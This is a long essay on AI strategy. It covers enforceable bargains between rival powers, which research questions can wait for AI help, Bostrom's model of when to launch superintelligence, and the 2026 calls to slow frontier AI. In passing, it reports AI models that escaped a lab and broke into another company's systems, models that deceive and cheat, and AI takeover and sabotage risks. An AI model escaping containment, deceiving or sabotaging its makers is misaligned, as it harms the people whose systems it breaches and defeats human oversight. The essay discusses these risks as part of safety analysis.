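The bargain also depends on extra resources mattering less and less to the rivals. A leader who wants to spread an ideology to as many planets as possible might value the last planet as much as the first. For that leader, a guaranteed fifth is worth as much as a one in five chance of everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse separately argue that cooperating may leave more to share, which could persuade even this leader. If racing carried a one in ten chance of destroying everything, the favourite's expected share would fall from 80 to 72 per cent, and a guaranteed 75 per cent would be better.

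### What would make the winner keep the promise

The bargain is worth little if the winner can break it. States usually keep treaties partly because they fear sanctions and a bad reputation, but a state that controls everything no longer needs anyone's goodwill. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is "very challenging" and suggest that AI could help.

The more complete the victory, the more valuable the bargain is beforehand, but the harder it is to enforce afterwards. If the loser kept its nuclear weapons, the winner would have a reason to honour the bargain, but the loser would also have had less to fear from the race.

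An unreliable agreement can still be worth signing if a party loses little by signing. Suppose the weaker rival relaxes after signing, so that its chance of winning falls from 20 to 5 per cent if the agreement collapses. On the square-root figures, the rival should sign only if it thinks the agreement has at least a 38 per cent chance of holding.

Both sides could hold the agreement together by growing at the same pace and punishing small violations before they become large. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear weapons, using satellites and inspections and limiting missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* lists the requirements: each side must be able to see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future.

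AI could make all of this harder, because a country might be able to build up the decisive technology in secret. Small leads could also grow quickly. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, two economies follow the same accelerating path, with one a single period ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as the other after one period and about 150 times after two. By the time the other side noticed a violation, it might no longer be able to punish the violator.

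AI could also enforce the terms. Each side could put some of its forces under AI systems that follow the treaty even against their owner's wishes, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled army strong enough to punish either of them. Nobody has trusted human commanders with such a force, because whoever captured it could use it to rule the world. An AI-controlled force could in principle be tamper-proof, but each side would have to verify that the other's systems would do what their designers claimed.

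These tools do not exist yet. Rivals have most to gain from signing an agreement while the outcome is uncertain, but the tools to enforce it will still be untested then. If good enforcement arrives only when one side is about to win, that side will have little reason to adopt it. People who recommend an early agreement are therefore also relying on future AI, which must arrive before the race is decided.

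The parties could start with a smaller agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if an agreement on AI were about to expire, both sides might race to be stronger than the other before renegotiating.

Another option is to try to prevent a single winner. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, proposes that the United States and China run a joint laboratory. The laboratory would build one model and adapt it into a version for each country, and the two countries would split the computing power for running AI roughly equally. Neither would have to wait for the other to hand anything over, though each would still need to check that the other was not training something better in secret.

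Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead proposes a project led by the United States and its allies, in which members hold equity. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the support of two thirds of the founding members. China would not be a founder. The rules would protect the smaller members only as long as the United States obeyed them.

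Shared control looks more reliable than a promise, because a rival could not break the agreement just by changing its mind. It also requires much more from the rivals today. The leading rival can promise to share gains it does not yet have, but joining a laboratory run on equal terms means giving up its lead now. The Forethought piece on early agreements presents it as uncertain, but somewhat likely, that a pact between great powers could be enforced. That seems a little optimistic for a pact that rests on promises, and more reasonable for one that divides computers and models from the start.

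People who sign early also know less about what they are signing. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders gained most of the wealth. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can sign away, and allowing judges to cancel agreements that were clearly foolish when signed. Between great powers, however, the winner could use a right to cancel as an excuse to back out.

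The same reasoning applies within a country, where enforcement is less of a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who would benefit from weaker limits on power, those people will resist strong ones. Courts, elections and police forces already exist to enforce such limits, at least until AI runs the police. Domestic limits are therefore better suited to early action than the pact with China, even though the pact could affect more people.

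### When the advice comes, what it is like and who gets it

Someone who plans to leave most problems to superintelligence still has reason to care how governments will use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that early work can change when its advice becomes available, what character it has and who receives it.

Governments' own rules may delay the advice. When the paper appeared in March 2025, civil servants in the United States and Britain who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. A ministry that needs six months to approve a new system will get no help from it in a crisis that lasts three weeks. Agencies could revise their purchasing rules, arrange confidentiality terms with AI companies and train their staff now. This is among the paper's most convincing proposals, because it costs little and would be useful even if AI improved slowly.

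The advice depends partly on model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave. If a system has instructions to obey both the American constitution and the president, somebody has to decide how sure it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Companies also have to decide whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or challenge his views, and whether it should help him gain power by legal but dangerous means. A system that refused to help would make the seizure of power described earlier harder. Treaties would also be easier if other countries could confirm that a system followed its specification, because they would know better what to expect from it.

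The weakness of this proposal is that a company can rewrite its specification at any time, and anyone planning a coup would want to. Early work on an AI's character will last only if outsiders can see the changes and have some power to object.

Access to the advice could be limited to the heads of a few companies or to influential people in one country, or it could be open to almost everyone. A small group with sole access may be hard for others to hold to account, but if everyone has access, some will ask how to make biological weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse want access to be as wide as possible without increasing other catastrophic risks, and they would spread data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so this work would have to start early.

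### What MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave until later

Not every dangerous technology is urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that nanotechnology (building structures atom by atom) could produce terrible weapons as well as medicines, but they would leave most work on it, and on technology that reshapes human preferences, until later.

They want research now on the rights of AI systems that might be conscious, but they do not propose granting as many rights as possible, because some could make it easier for AI to take power. *Which questions can't we punt?* proposes postponing more than they do.

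What people can defer also depends on the order of events. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* considers a path on which AI improves itself while the rest of the world still looks much as it does today. On that path, it makes more sense to prepare for automated safety research and leave other changes to superintelligence. Nobody knows which path the world is on. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even careful observers in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges, so they favour measures that improve decisions in general.

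### If superintelligence cannot be aligned

Some critics object that the paper assumes people will be able to align superintelligence, or at least control it. If they cannot, an agreement about how to share its benefits is pointless, and people should put their effort into stopping anyone from building it. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that alignment is certain to succeed, and they describe losing control to AI as a stark and underappreciated danger. But much of their advice, including the space treaty, loses value as an AI takeover becomes more likely.

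The arguments about timing hold up better. People could use AI of intermediate ability to seize power whether or not anyone can align a superintelligence. Time lags would matter even more, since a ban on superintelligence is useless once somebody has built it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation known for its warnings about AI, proposes such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. Countries would need time to negotiate the agreement and set up ways of checking on one another. Its prospects would also depend on who was in office, and perhaps on nobody yet feeling sure of winning the race to superintelligence.

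The proposals about AI advice do much worse. Making superintelligent help available sooner, or to more people, would add to the danger if nobody could control it. Starting the acceleration earlier, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest could spread it over a longer period, would also add to the danger in that case, because nobody knows exactly when AI will begin to improve itself rapidly. The bargain between rivals would lose its most ambitious form of enforcement, an AI-controlled army, because the army would be no more trustworthy than the AI controlling it.

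## The case for sorting tasks by when they are needed

Someone who accepts parts of both arguments still has to decide what to work on this year. *Which questions can't we punt?* offers a rule for researchers in AI strategy, who study what governments, companies and others should do as AI advances. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, wrote it with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar and posted it on 23 February 2026. They start from the premise that the field has more open questions than it has people or time to answer them. They would therefore assume that a question about the late stages of the transition to advanced AI can wait, unless there is an active reason to answer it now.

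This means researchers have to show why a topic should be studied now. Vaintrob and her coauthors don't think it is enough for a topic to be important and studied by few people, though researchers often choose topics for those reasons. The division of resources in space easily meets both criteria, but they argue that a topic few people study today may get a hundred times as much work, mostly from AI, before anyone needs the answer.

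There are other ways to choose what to work on. Some people believe the strategy is settled and only the details of carrying it out remain. Others start with whatever will matter most in the end, and still others follow their curiosity because they doubt anyone can set priorities well. The three researchers see a place for each of these approaches and want their own rule to guide much, but not all, of the field's effort.

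### The early period

The early period ends soon after strategic research capacity has grown a hundredfold, which the three researchers guess will take about five years. AI's other effects don't determine when it ends, so the period could be eventful or quiet. If AI can run offices and armies well before it can do good strategic research, people may face mass unemployment or an attempted coup while they still do most of the strategic thinking. If AI becomes good at strategic research first, the period may end before much else has changed. In either case, the researchers expect it to end before superintelligence exists, unless progress is extremely sudden.

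To apply the rule, a researcher has to know when somebody will need the answer, which can be years before the problem arrives. Suppose AI-designed diseases become a serious threat in 2034, and a network for detecting new diseases takes five years to build. Somebody then has to decide what to build by 2029. A researcher who looked only at the date of the threat would postpone the question until it was too late to have the network ready.

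The rule also applies only to questions. A commenter on the memo pointed out that strategy is among the most purely intellectual kinds of work, whereas other preparation, such as biological monitoring and defence, can have long lead times.

### What to keep and what to postpone

The questions the three researchers would keep are mostly about the next few years. They ask which effects of AI will come first, which dangers could arrive before much help from AI does, and whether people can change that order by speeding up some uses of AI and slowing down others. They also ask which checks on power will stop working once AI does much of the work of government and business. People have to predict these failures because, once a check has visibly failed, whoever benefited may be able to block its repair.

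They would look further ahead only to decide what position to aim for at the end of the early period, and not much beyond the point at which the world economy has grown a hundredfold. Working backwards from the best final outcome is possible in principle, but they doubt that anyone can do it reliably across several eras, each with its own vast range of options.

The further away the period a question concerns, the more general the question has to be to deserve attention now. The rule therefore sets aside specific questions about distant periods without setting aside the whole field they belong to.

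| Field | Worth some work now | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems; what role legal systems play today | A legal code for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| AI safety | Dangers from misaligned systems before superintelligence; systems reliable enough to trust with harder problems | Plans for a superintelligence that appears in a world otherwise like today's |
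| Coups | Coups that nearer-term AI makes possible; coalitions to guard against later ones | Direct defences against coups that need much stronger AI |
| Space | Concepts, coalitions and a modest survey of what might happen | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether AI able to make deals will exist before people want to make them | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to take a deal instead of sabotaging its makers |
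| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other) | Its conceptual foundations; any cases that matter early | Detailed arguments about what it implies |

*Which questions can't we punt?* makes some general exceptions to deferring work. Researchers should often spend a little time getting a rough first answer even to a question that seems able to wait, in case it can't. Asking when a problem will arise is also often useful, since the rest of the sorting depends on the answer.

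Concepts are another exception. AI may be able to do research using the concepts people give it before it can devise good new ones. If so, a clearer idea of what kind of thing an AI system is, or of what makes a check on power effective, would make much of the later AI work more useful. One commenter was sceptical because conceptual work seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. The slowness is a reason to start early, but if nobody can tell good conceptual work from bad, AI could build a great deal on a mistake.

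The same commenter suggested another reason to work on a question that can wait. Researchers who have tried to answer it themselves may be better at judging an AI's answer, just as it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do. That would justify a serious attempt at a few examples, though probably not at the whole topic.

### From a filter to a discount

In the main reply in the comments, Ord agreed that the argument works for any topic certain to receive more than 100 times as much work before the answer is due, but he thinks such certainty is rare. The fastest progress might happen inside one company that does not study the topic. The topic might need a kind of thinking that AI is slower to acquire, or people might need the answer sooner than they expected.

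Suppose that AI adds enough work to multiply the total on a topic by k, with probability p, and otherwise adds nothing. Let the value of an extra year of work be inversely proportional to the total, as in the earlier arithmetic on swamping. (Economists call these logarithmic returns, and they mean that every doubling of the total adds the same amount of value.) If the help comes, a year of work done now is worth 1/k of what it would have been worth without the help. If the help does not come, the year keeps its full value. Weighting these two outcomes by their chances gives the fraction of its value that the work keeps on average:

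1 − p + p/k

When k is 100, this is 0.505 if p is 50 per cent and 0.109 if p is 90 per cent. An even chance of enormous help therefore only roughly halves the value of working on the topic today.

Someone choosing a single project should pick a late-stage topic only if it is at least about twice as good as the best alternative when the odds of AI help are even, or about nine times as good when the chance is 90 per cent. Suppose a specialist in space law has a late-stage project that would be three times as valuable as her best early one if no AI help came. At even odds, it is still worth about 1.5 times as much as the early project, and she should stay with it. At 90 per cent, it is worth only a third as much, and she should switch. Ord thinks it is not especially rare for someone's best project in one category to be more than twice as good as their best in another. If so, timing should affect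 many choices but not settle them by itself.

The same reasoning shows how a whole field should divide its effort. Suppose it spends 100 person-years on a topic for which no AI help will come in time, and must decide how much to spend on an equally important topic with a 50 per cent chance of overwhelming help. The last year spent on each topic should have the same value, since otherwise the field would gain by moving a year from one to the other. The last year on the first topic is worth 1/100. If the field spends b years on the second, the last one is worth about 0.5/b, ignoring the tiny amount it would be worth if the help came. The two values are equal when b is 50, so the field should spend about 50 person-years on the second topic. If the chance of help is 90 per cent, the last year is worth about 0.1/b, and the field should spend about 10.

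The late-stage topic therefore deserves about half as much effort as the other in the first case, and about a tenth as much in the second. A field with equal numbers of early and late topics would then spend a third of all effort on the late ones at even odds, and about an eleventh at 90 per cent. Ord thinks this is more than the rough first answers the memo allows for.

These percentages depend on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of an extra year fell with the square of the total, a topic with a 90 per cent chance of help should get about 32 per cent of the effort, because the first few years on any topic would be very valuable. If it fell with the square root, the figure would be just over 1 per cent, which is close to filtering the topic out. Logarithmic returns are a common assumption, but nobody has measured the returns to research on space governance.

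Even on Ord's assumption, applying the discount may lead to much the same choices as applying the filter for now. Whether a topic deserves more work depends on how much it has already had as well as on when people will need the answer, and Vaintrob and her coauthors observe that many areas of AI strategy already concentrate on late-stage issues. Suppose a field has spent 100 person-years on an early topic and another 100 on an equally important late topic with a 90 per cent chance of help. The next person-year is worth about nine times as much on the early topic, and work on that topic remains worth more until its total passes about 900 person-years. New researchers would then be right to ignore the late topic for a long time, even though the field was right to put some work into it.

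### When the help is only partial

Ord assumed that AI would provide either overwhelming help or none, and was not sure how best to relax this assumption. One way is to try smaller values of k. The table shows what share of its value today's work would keep.

| AI multiplies total work by | 50% chance of help | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.109 |
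| 100 | 0.505 | 0.109 | 0.020 |

Modest help is a weak reason to wait, however likely it is. An almost certain doubling of the work on a topic reduces the value of working on it now by only about half, about as much as an even chance of a hundredfold increase would. Once the help is large, making it larger changes little unless it is also nearly certain. If the increase is 90 per cent likely, raising it from a hundredfold to a thousandfold lowers the value of working now only from 0.109 to 0.101 of what it would be without the help. So people who disagree about whether a question can wait should argue mainly about whether the help will come in time, rather than how large it will be.

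If several amounts of help are possible, the right discount is the average of 1/k over all of them, where k is the factor by which help multiplies the work. With an even chance of no help or a hundredfold increase, work done now keeps 50.5 per cent of its value, the average of 1 and 1/100. Averaging the amounts of help first gives a multiplier of 50.5 and a value of only 2 per cent, about a twenty-fifth of the correct figure.

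The bad outcomes therefore need the closest attention. Ord's example assumes no help at all in half of the cases. If ordinary growth and weak AI tools still doubled the amount of work done in those cases, the figure would fall from 0.505 to 0.255. Making the good half of the cases ten times better would hardly change the figure.

Help can also be partial in that AI may do some parts of a topic well and others badly. It might read every treaty ever signed and list how each one failed, while people still had to decide how to divide space fairly. A single value of k for the whole topic would then understate the value of working on fairness and overstate the value of reading treaties. It would be better to estimate the help for each part separately.

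### Planning for the cases where help does not come

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's mathematics but doubted that it should be treated as a simple cut in the value of a topic. If there is a 90 per cent chance of hundredfold help, about 92 per cent of the expected value of working now comes from the 10 per cent of cases in which the help fails. Anyone who does the work should therefore design it for those cases, which may be quite different from the most likely future.

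If AI help is plentiful, nobody will need a researcher's report on space governance. If one company is racing ahead and its staff have no time to study the subject, a long academic report may be useless too, and a two-page summary of which decisions would be hard to reverse might do more good. The discount assumes that the researcher writes something useful in that second situation. If she plans for the normal case, her work may have almost no value in either situation. Ord agreed that reasoning within those cases is technically correct. He thinks it is fairly easy to do during a project, when the researcher can imagine that no AI advice will arrive, but harder when choosing between projects.

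Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people have more influence in the cases where help fails, and was unsure. He expects those cases to go significantly worse, but a bad situation could be one that a little early work would rescue or one that is beyond rescue. The figure of 0.109 would rise to 0.309 if work done now counted three times as much where help fails, and fall to 0.042 if it counted a third as much.

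People can also make the help more likely to come, and both men think this could be important. Under the formula, with logarithmic returns, a hundredfold increase in work on a topic is worth nearly seven doublings. If the chance of that increase is 50 per cent, raising the chance by one percentage point does as much good as expanding today's research on the topic by almost 10 per cent. If the chance is 90 per cent, the same rise does as much good as expanding today's research by about half, because ordinary research is then so likely to prove redundant. A project that made AI useful for strategy could raise the chance for many topics at once. One commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all or concentrate on handing it over to AI successfully, but added that doing the research might be one of the best ways to prepare the handover.

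Ord and Cotton-Barratt also disagreed about how confident anyone can be that a topic will get a very large amount of AI analysis in time. Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90 per cent sure. Cotton-Barratt thinks higher confidence is sometimes reasonable, because if AI causes enormous progress in many areas, some of the things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others, and the analysis will probably come well before the hardest of them. He compares this to someone before the industrial revolution predicting that people would be much better able to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. With hundredfold help from AI, raising confidence from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the value of early work from 0.109 to 0.020.

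The analogy is persuasive for projects like settling other galaxies, which need enormous industrial progress first. It is much less persuasive for coups, which people have carried out for thousands of years without AI. Ord's reasons for doubt also apply unevenly. AI could become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy, which would be a problem for dividing space fairly. Outside researchers might have no access to the best tools. And an idea may have to be ready years before a decision, because officials and voters need time to get used to it. That last reason is strong for anything that needs a law, but weak for a technical question that a few specialists will settle.

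The disagreement arises because Cotton-Barratt takes timely help from AI tools as the default and then considers how it might fail, whereas Ord gives that default less weight. Cotton-Barratt expects the help partly because the tools are an obvious thing to build and many people will want them. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes designs for such tools, which would use near-term AI to give people a more accurate picture of their situation. Forethought published the designs to encourage others to build them, so they show that the idea is plausible but not that the tools will be ready in time. Cotton-Barratt would commit only part of the field's effort to plans that assume timely help, provided that those plans would not be actively harmful if the help failed.

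### How AI welfare divides

Researchers on AI welfare study whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally and how people should treat them if so. Their field is an example of how a single discount for a whole field can mislead. Vaintrob and her coauthors would postpone questions such as how companies should respond to different kinds of statements AI systems make about themselves, or which ways of deploying a system would improve its welfare. They assume that AI systems with morally important interests will not exist in large numbers very soon. Later researchers should then have better evidence and far more help analysing it.

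A commenter agreed that those questions can wait, but thought other work on AI welfare was much better done now. Companies and the public may settle into habits of treating AI systems before anyone has done the careful research, and bad habits could be hard to change. The commenter therefore wanted people to start studying measures that take few resources and, more ambitiously, to establish good norms that are similarly undemanding. For example, a company might keep copies of its retired models. This would use a little storage space, but if researchers later concluded that deleting models was harmful, no amount of AI research could bring back a model that nobody had kept.

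The commenter also thought the subject may soon attract wide attention, perhaps for bad or misleading reasons, and that people who enter the debate early could make it saner. Later AI would find it hard to replace their influence, because even if it wrote better essays, they might change few opinions once the public had made up its mind.

The commenter expected to disagree with the memo here, but *Which questions can't we punt?* also favours looking at provisional and preventive measures, at which decisions might be hard to reverse, and at what the public is likely to come to believe. They mostly disagree about how much of this work to do. The memo presumes that AI welfare can wait and makes exceptions, while the commenter thinks the risk of bad norms is a good enough reason to support the work now. On the discount view, the two parts of the field have different values of p. There may be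 a 95 per cent chance that later AI will supply the detailed theory of welfare, but a much smaller chance that it will arrive before companies have settled their habits.

The division is imperfect because some norms depend on the details. Companies can store old models without a theory of which systems have feelings, but they need one to set a norm about believing what AI systems say about themselves, since a system can be trained to claim feelings or to deny them. A firm rule now might entrench a mistake, so it would be safer for companies to keep records of how they trained each system and leave the rule until researchers know how to interpret such claims.

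## The case for keeping choices open and buying time

Postponing a question helps only if there is still time to answer it later. Some people would therefore slow the transition to advanced AI, or avoid irreversible steps, so that people can do more of the preparation later, with better knowledge and tools.

### What it is worth to wait and learn

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that a planner who simply averages the possible outcomes will develop too readily, because the average leaves out option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

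Suppose an irreversible act brings a gain of 10 now, followed by an equal chance of a further gain of 30 or a loss of 40. Acting now is worth 10 + 15 − 20, or 5, on average, which is better than the 0 from never acting. But a planner who waits to learn the later outcome, and acts only if it is good, gains 30 half the time. Waiting is worth 15 on average, because avoiding the possible loss of 40 more than makes up for giving up the immediate 10.

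This assumes that she will still be able to act. If the chance of that is q, waiting is worth 15q, which is less than 5 when q is below one third. The same reasoning therefore favours waiting before building a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, but hurrying to sign a treaty that the other side will probably refuse next year.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if the planner learns something from it. If her tests are imperfect, they must point to the right outcome at least 71 per cent of the time for waiting to beat acting now. If she could undo a bad result for less than 20, she would do best to act at once and reverse course if necessary. Similarly, signing a treaty with a workable exit clause can be better than signing a permanent one or waiting to sign one.

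### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. A launch with probability x of killing everyone would therefore give people 1,400 × (1 − x) years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

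That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, a planner can also wait. Let m₀ be the yearly rate at which people die before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and s the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's assumptions imply that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

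(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

When research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105 and the planner should launch once the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. Another year of research removes enough risk to outweigh the deaths that occur during that year only while the risk is above that level. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports.

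| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

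It makes sense to wait only a short time if research is very fast, because it will soon be done, or very slow, because waiting would gain little.

The results depend heavily on how people value the distant future. If they discount it by 3 per cent a year, a planner facing a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, she should again launch at once. The results depend just as much on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, a planner facing a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait almost 11 years instead of 8 months.

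Bostrom's model counts only people alive now. Suppose a ten-year delay would halve the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent. Launching at once would then give these people an average of 1,120 years of life, while waiting would give them about 990, because more than a fifth of them would die first. Someone who also cares about people who could live in later centuries would mainly compare an 80 per cent chance that humanity survives with a 90 per cent chance, and would wait. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on this wider view. He left that view out of the new paper for length, and emphasizes that the best date overall depends on factors he did not cover.

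### When a pause does the most good

Bostrom also distinguishes the years before anyone has AGI from a deliberate pause between having it and using it widely. Researchers should learn faster once they can test the real system. In all eight of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, then by 25 per cent over the next year, and much more slowly after that. The risk roughly halves in those first 1.3 years, whereas five years of research before AGI, at 5 per cent a year, would remove less than a quarter of it.

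If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. A planner who could also choose when AGI arrives would skip the five years of slower research, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, however, the planner would not hurry at all.

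Most of the case for hurrying depends on the burst of rapid learning, which is an assumption. Hurrying would also leave less time to negotiate treaties, change laws or train officials, and the model does not account for this. A pause after AGI exists is useful only if its makers can also keep the system contained. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and broken into another company's systems, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

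In his most realistic version, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the system is when the pause begins. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the remaining risk by another fifth. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because the planner can launch early when the tests go well, although the risk rises slightly. Testing helps in both cases because the planner decides in advance how to respond to the results and leaves the launch date open, so it would be useless to a company that had already committed to a date.

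### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world may need "the option to buy time". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagree about a slowdown could sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

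Within weeks, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable version of the OpenAI agents could do catastrophic damage. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

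Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn far more from them. Amodei and Bostrom agree that extra time is worth more late in AI development than early. However, Amodei wants to start slowing down before AGI exists, while in Bostrom's model it is often better to speed up until then.

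Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry had to slow down.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, and it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

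*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. If every company waited 60 to 90 days after each improvement, starting in January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about three and a half to five months later. Fourteen-day waits would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The postponed training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. These figures are the middle values of very wide ranges. Even the proposed law would gain less than half of the shorter period that Amodei asked for in September, unless regulators lengthened the wait.

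Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, though he thinks the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the figure to 85. He supposes that it may take six more generations of Claude models to reach the dangerous level once AI is improving itself. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the waits would total 12 weeks.

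*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders can't check the delay. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. The post's author still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay in the legal documents for its share sale, where a false statement would be risky. Evaluators with full access could remove much of this doubt.

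### Competition and the cost of delay

A company that slows down alone gives the world very little extra time. If the leader is four months ahead and stops for a year, its nearest rival takes the lead after four months, and that rival may be less careful. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back one model from February to June.

The same problem arises between countries. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed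 determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei's plan requires less of governments, but it will work only if a year or two of research is enough. Nobody has shown that it is, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Governments showed little interest in either plan at first. President Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

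A badly designed pause could leave the world worse off. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the research into secret military programmes. If companies kept collecting chips and improving their methods during the pause, AI could advance suddenly once the pause ended, and society would have had no practice with the intermediate models.

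If advanced AI is delayed, some people will also die who might have lived. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A year's delay would cause fewer than 62 million deaths, because new treatments take years to test and distribute and cannot prevent every death, but the number could still be very large.

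Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. In it, one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year among today's 8.2 billion people, more than three times the actual number. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a year's delay in his model has to reduce that risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, but at the actual death rate it has to reduce it by only about half a point. The difference shrinks for longer delays, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Still, a slowdown of a year or two looks easier to justify than it does in the model, even for someone who cares only about people now alive, as long as it improves safety.

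Delaying advanced AI would harm some people more than others. An 80-year-old with heart disease may not survive the delay, while her healthy granddaughter can wait for the risks to fall. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who are often old, ill or poor, would usually favour an earlier launch.

### Agreements that take effect at a trigger

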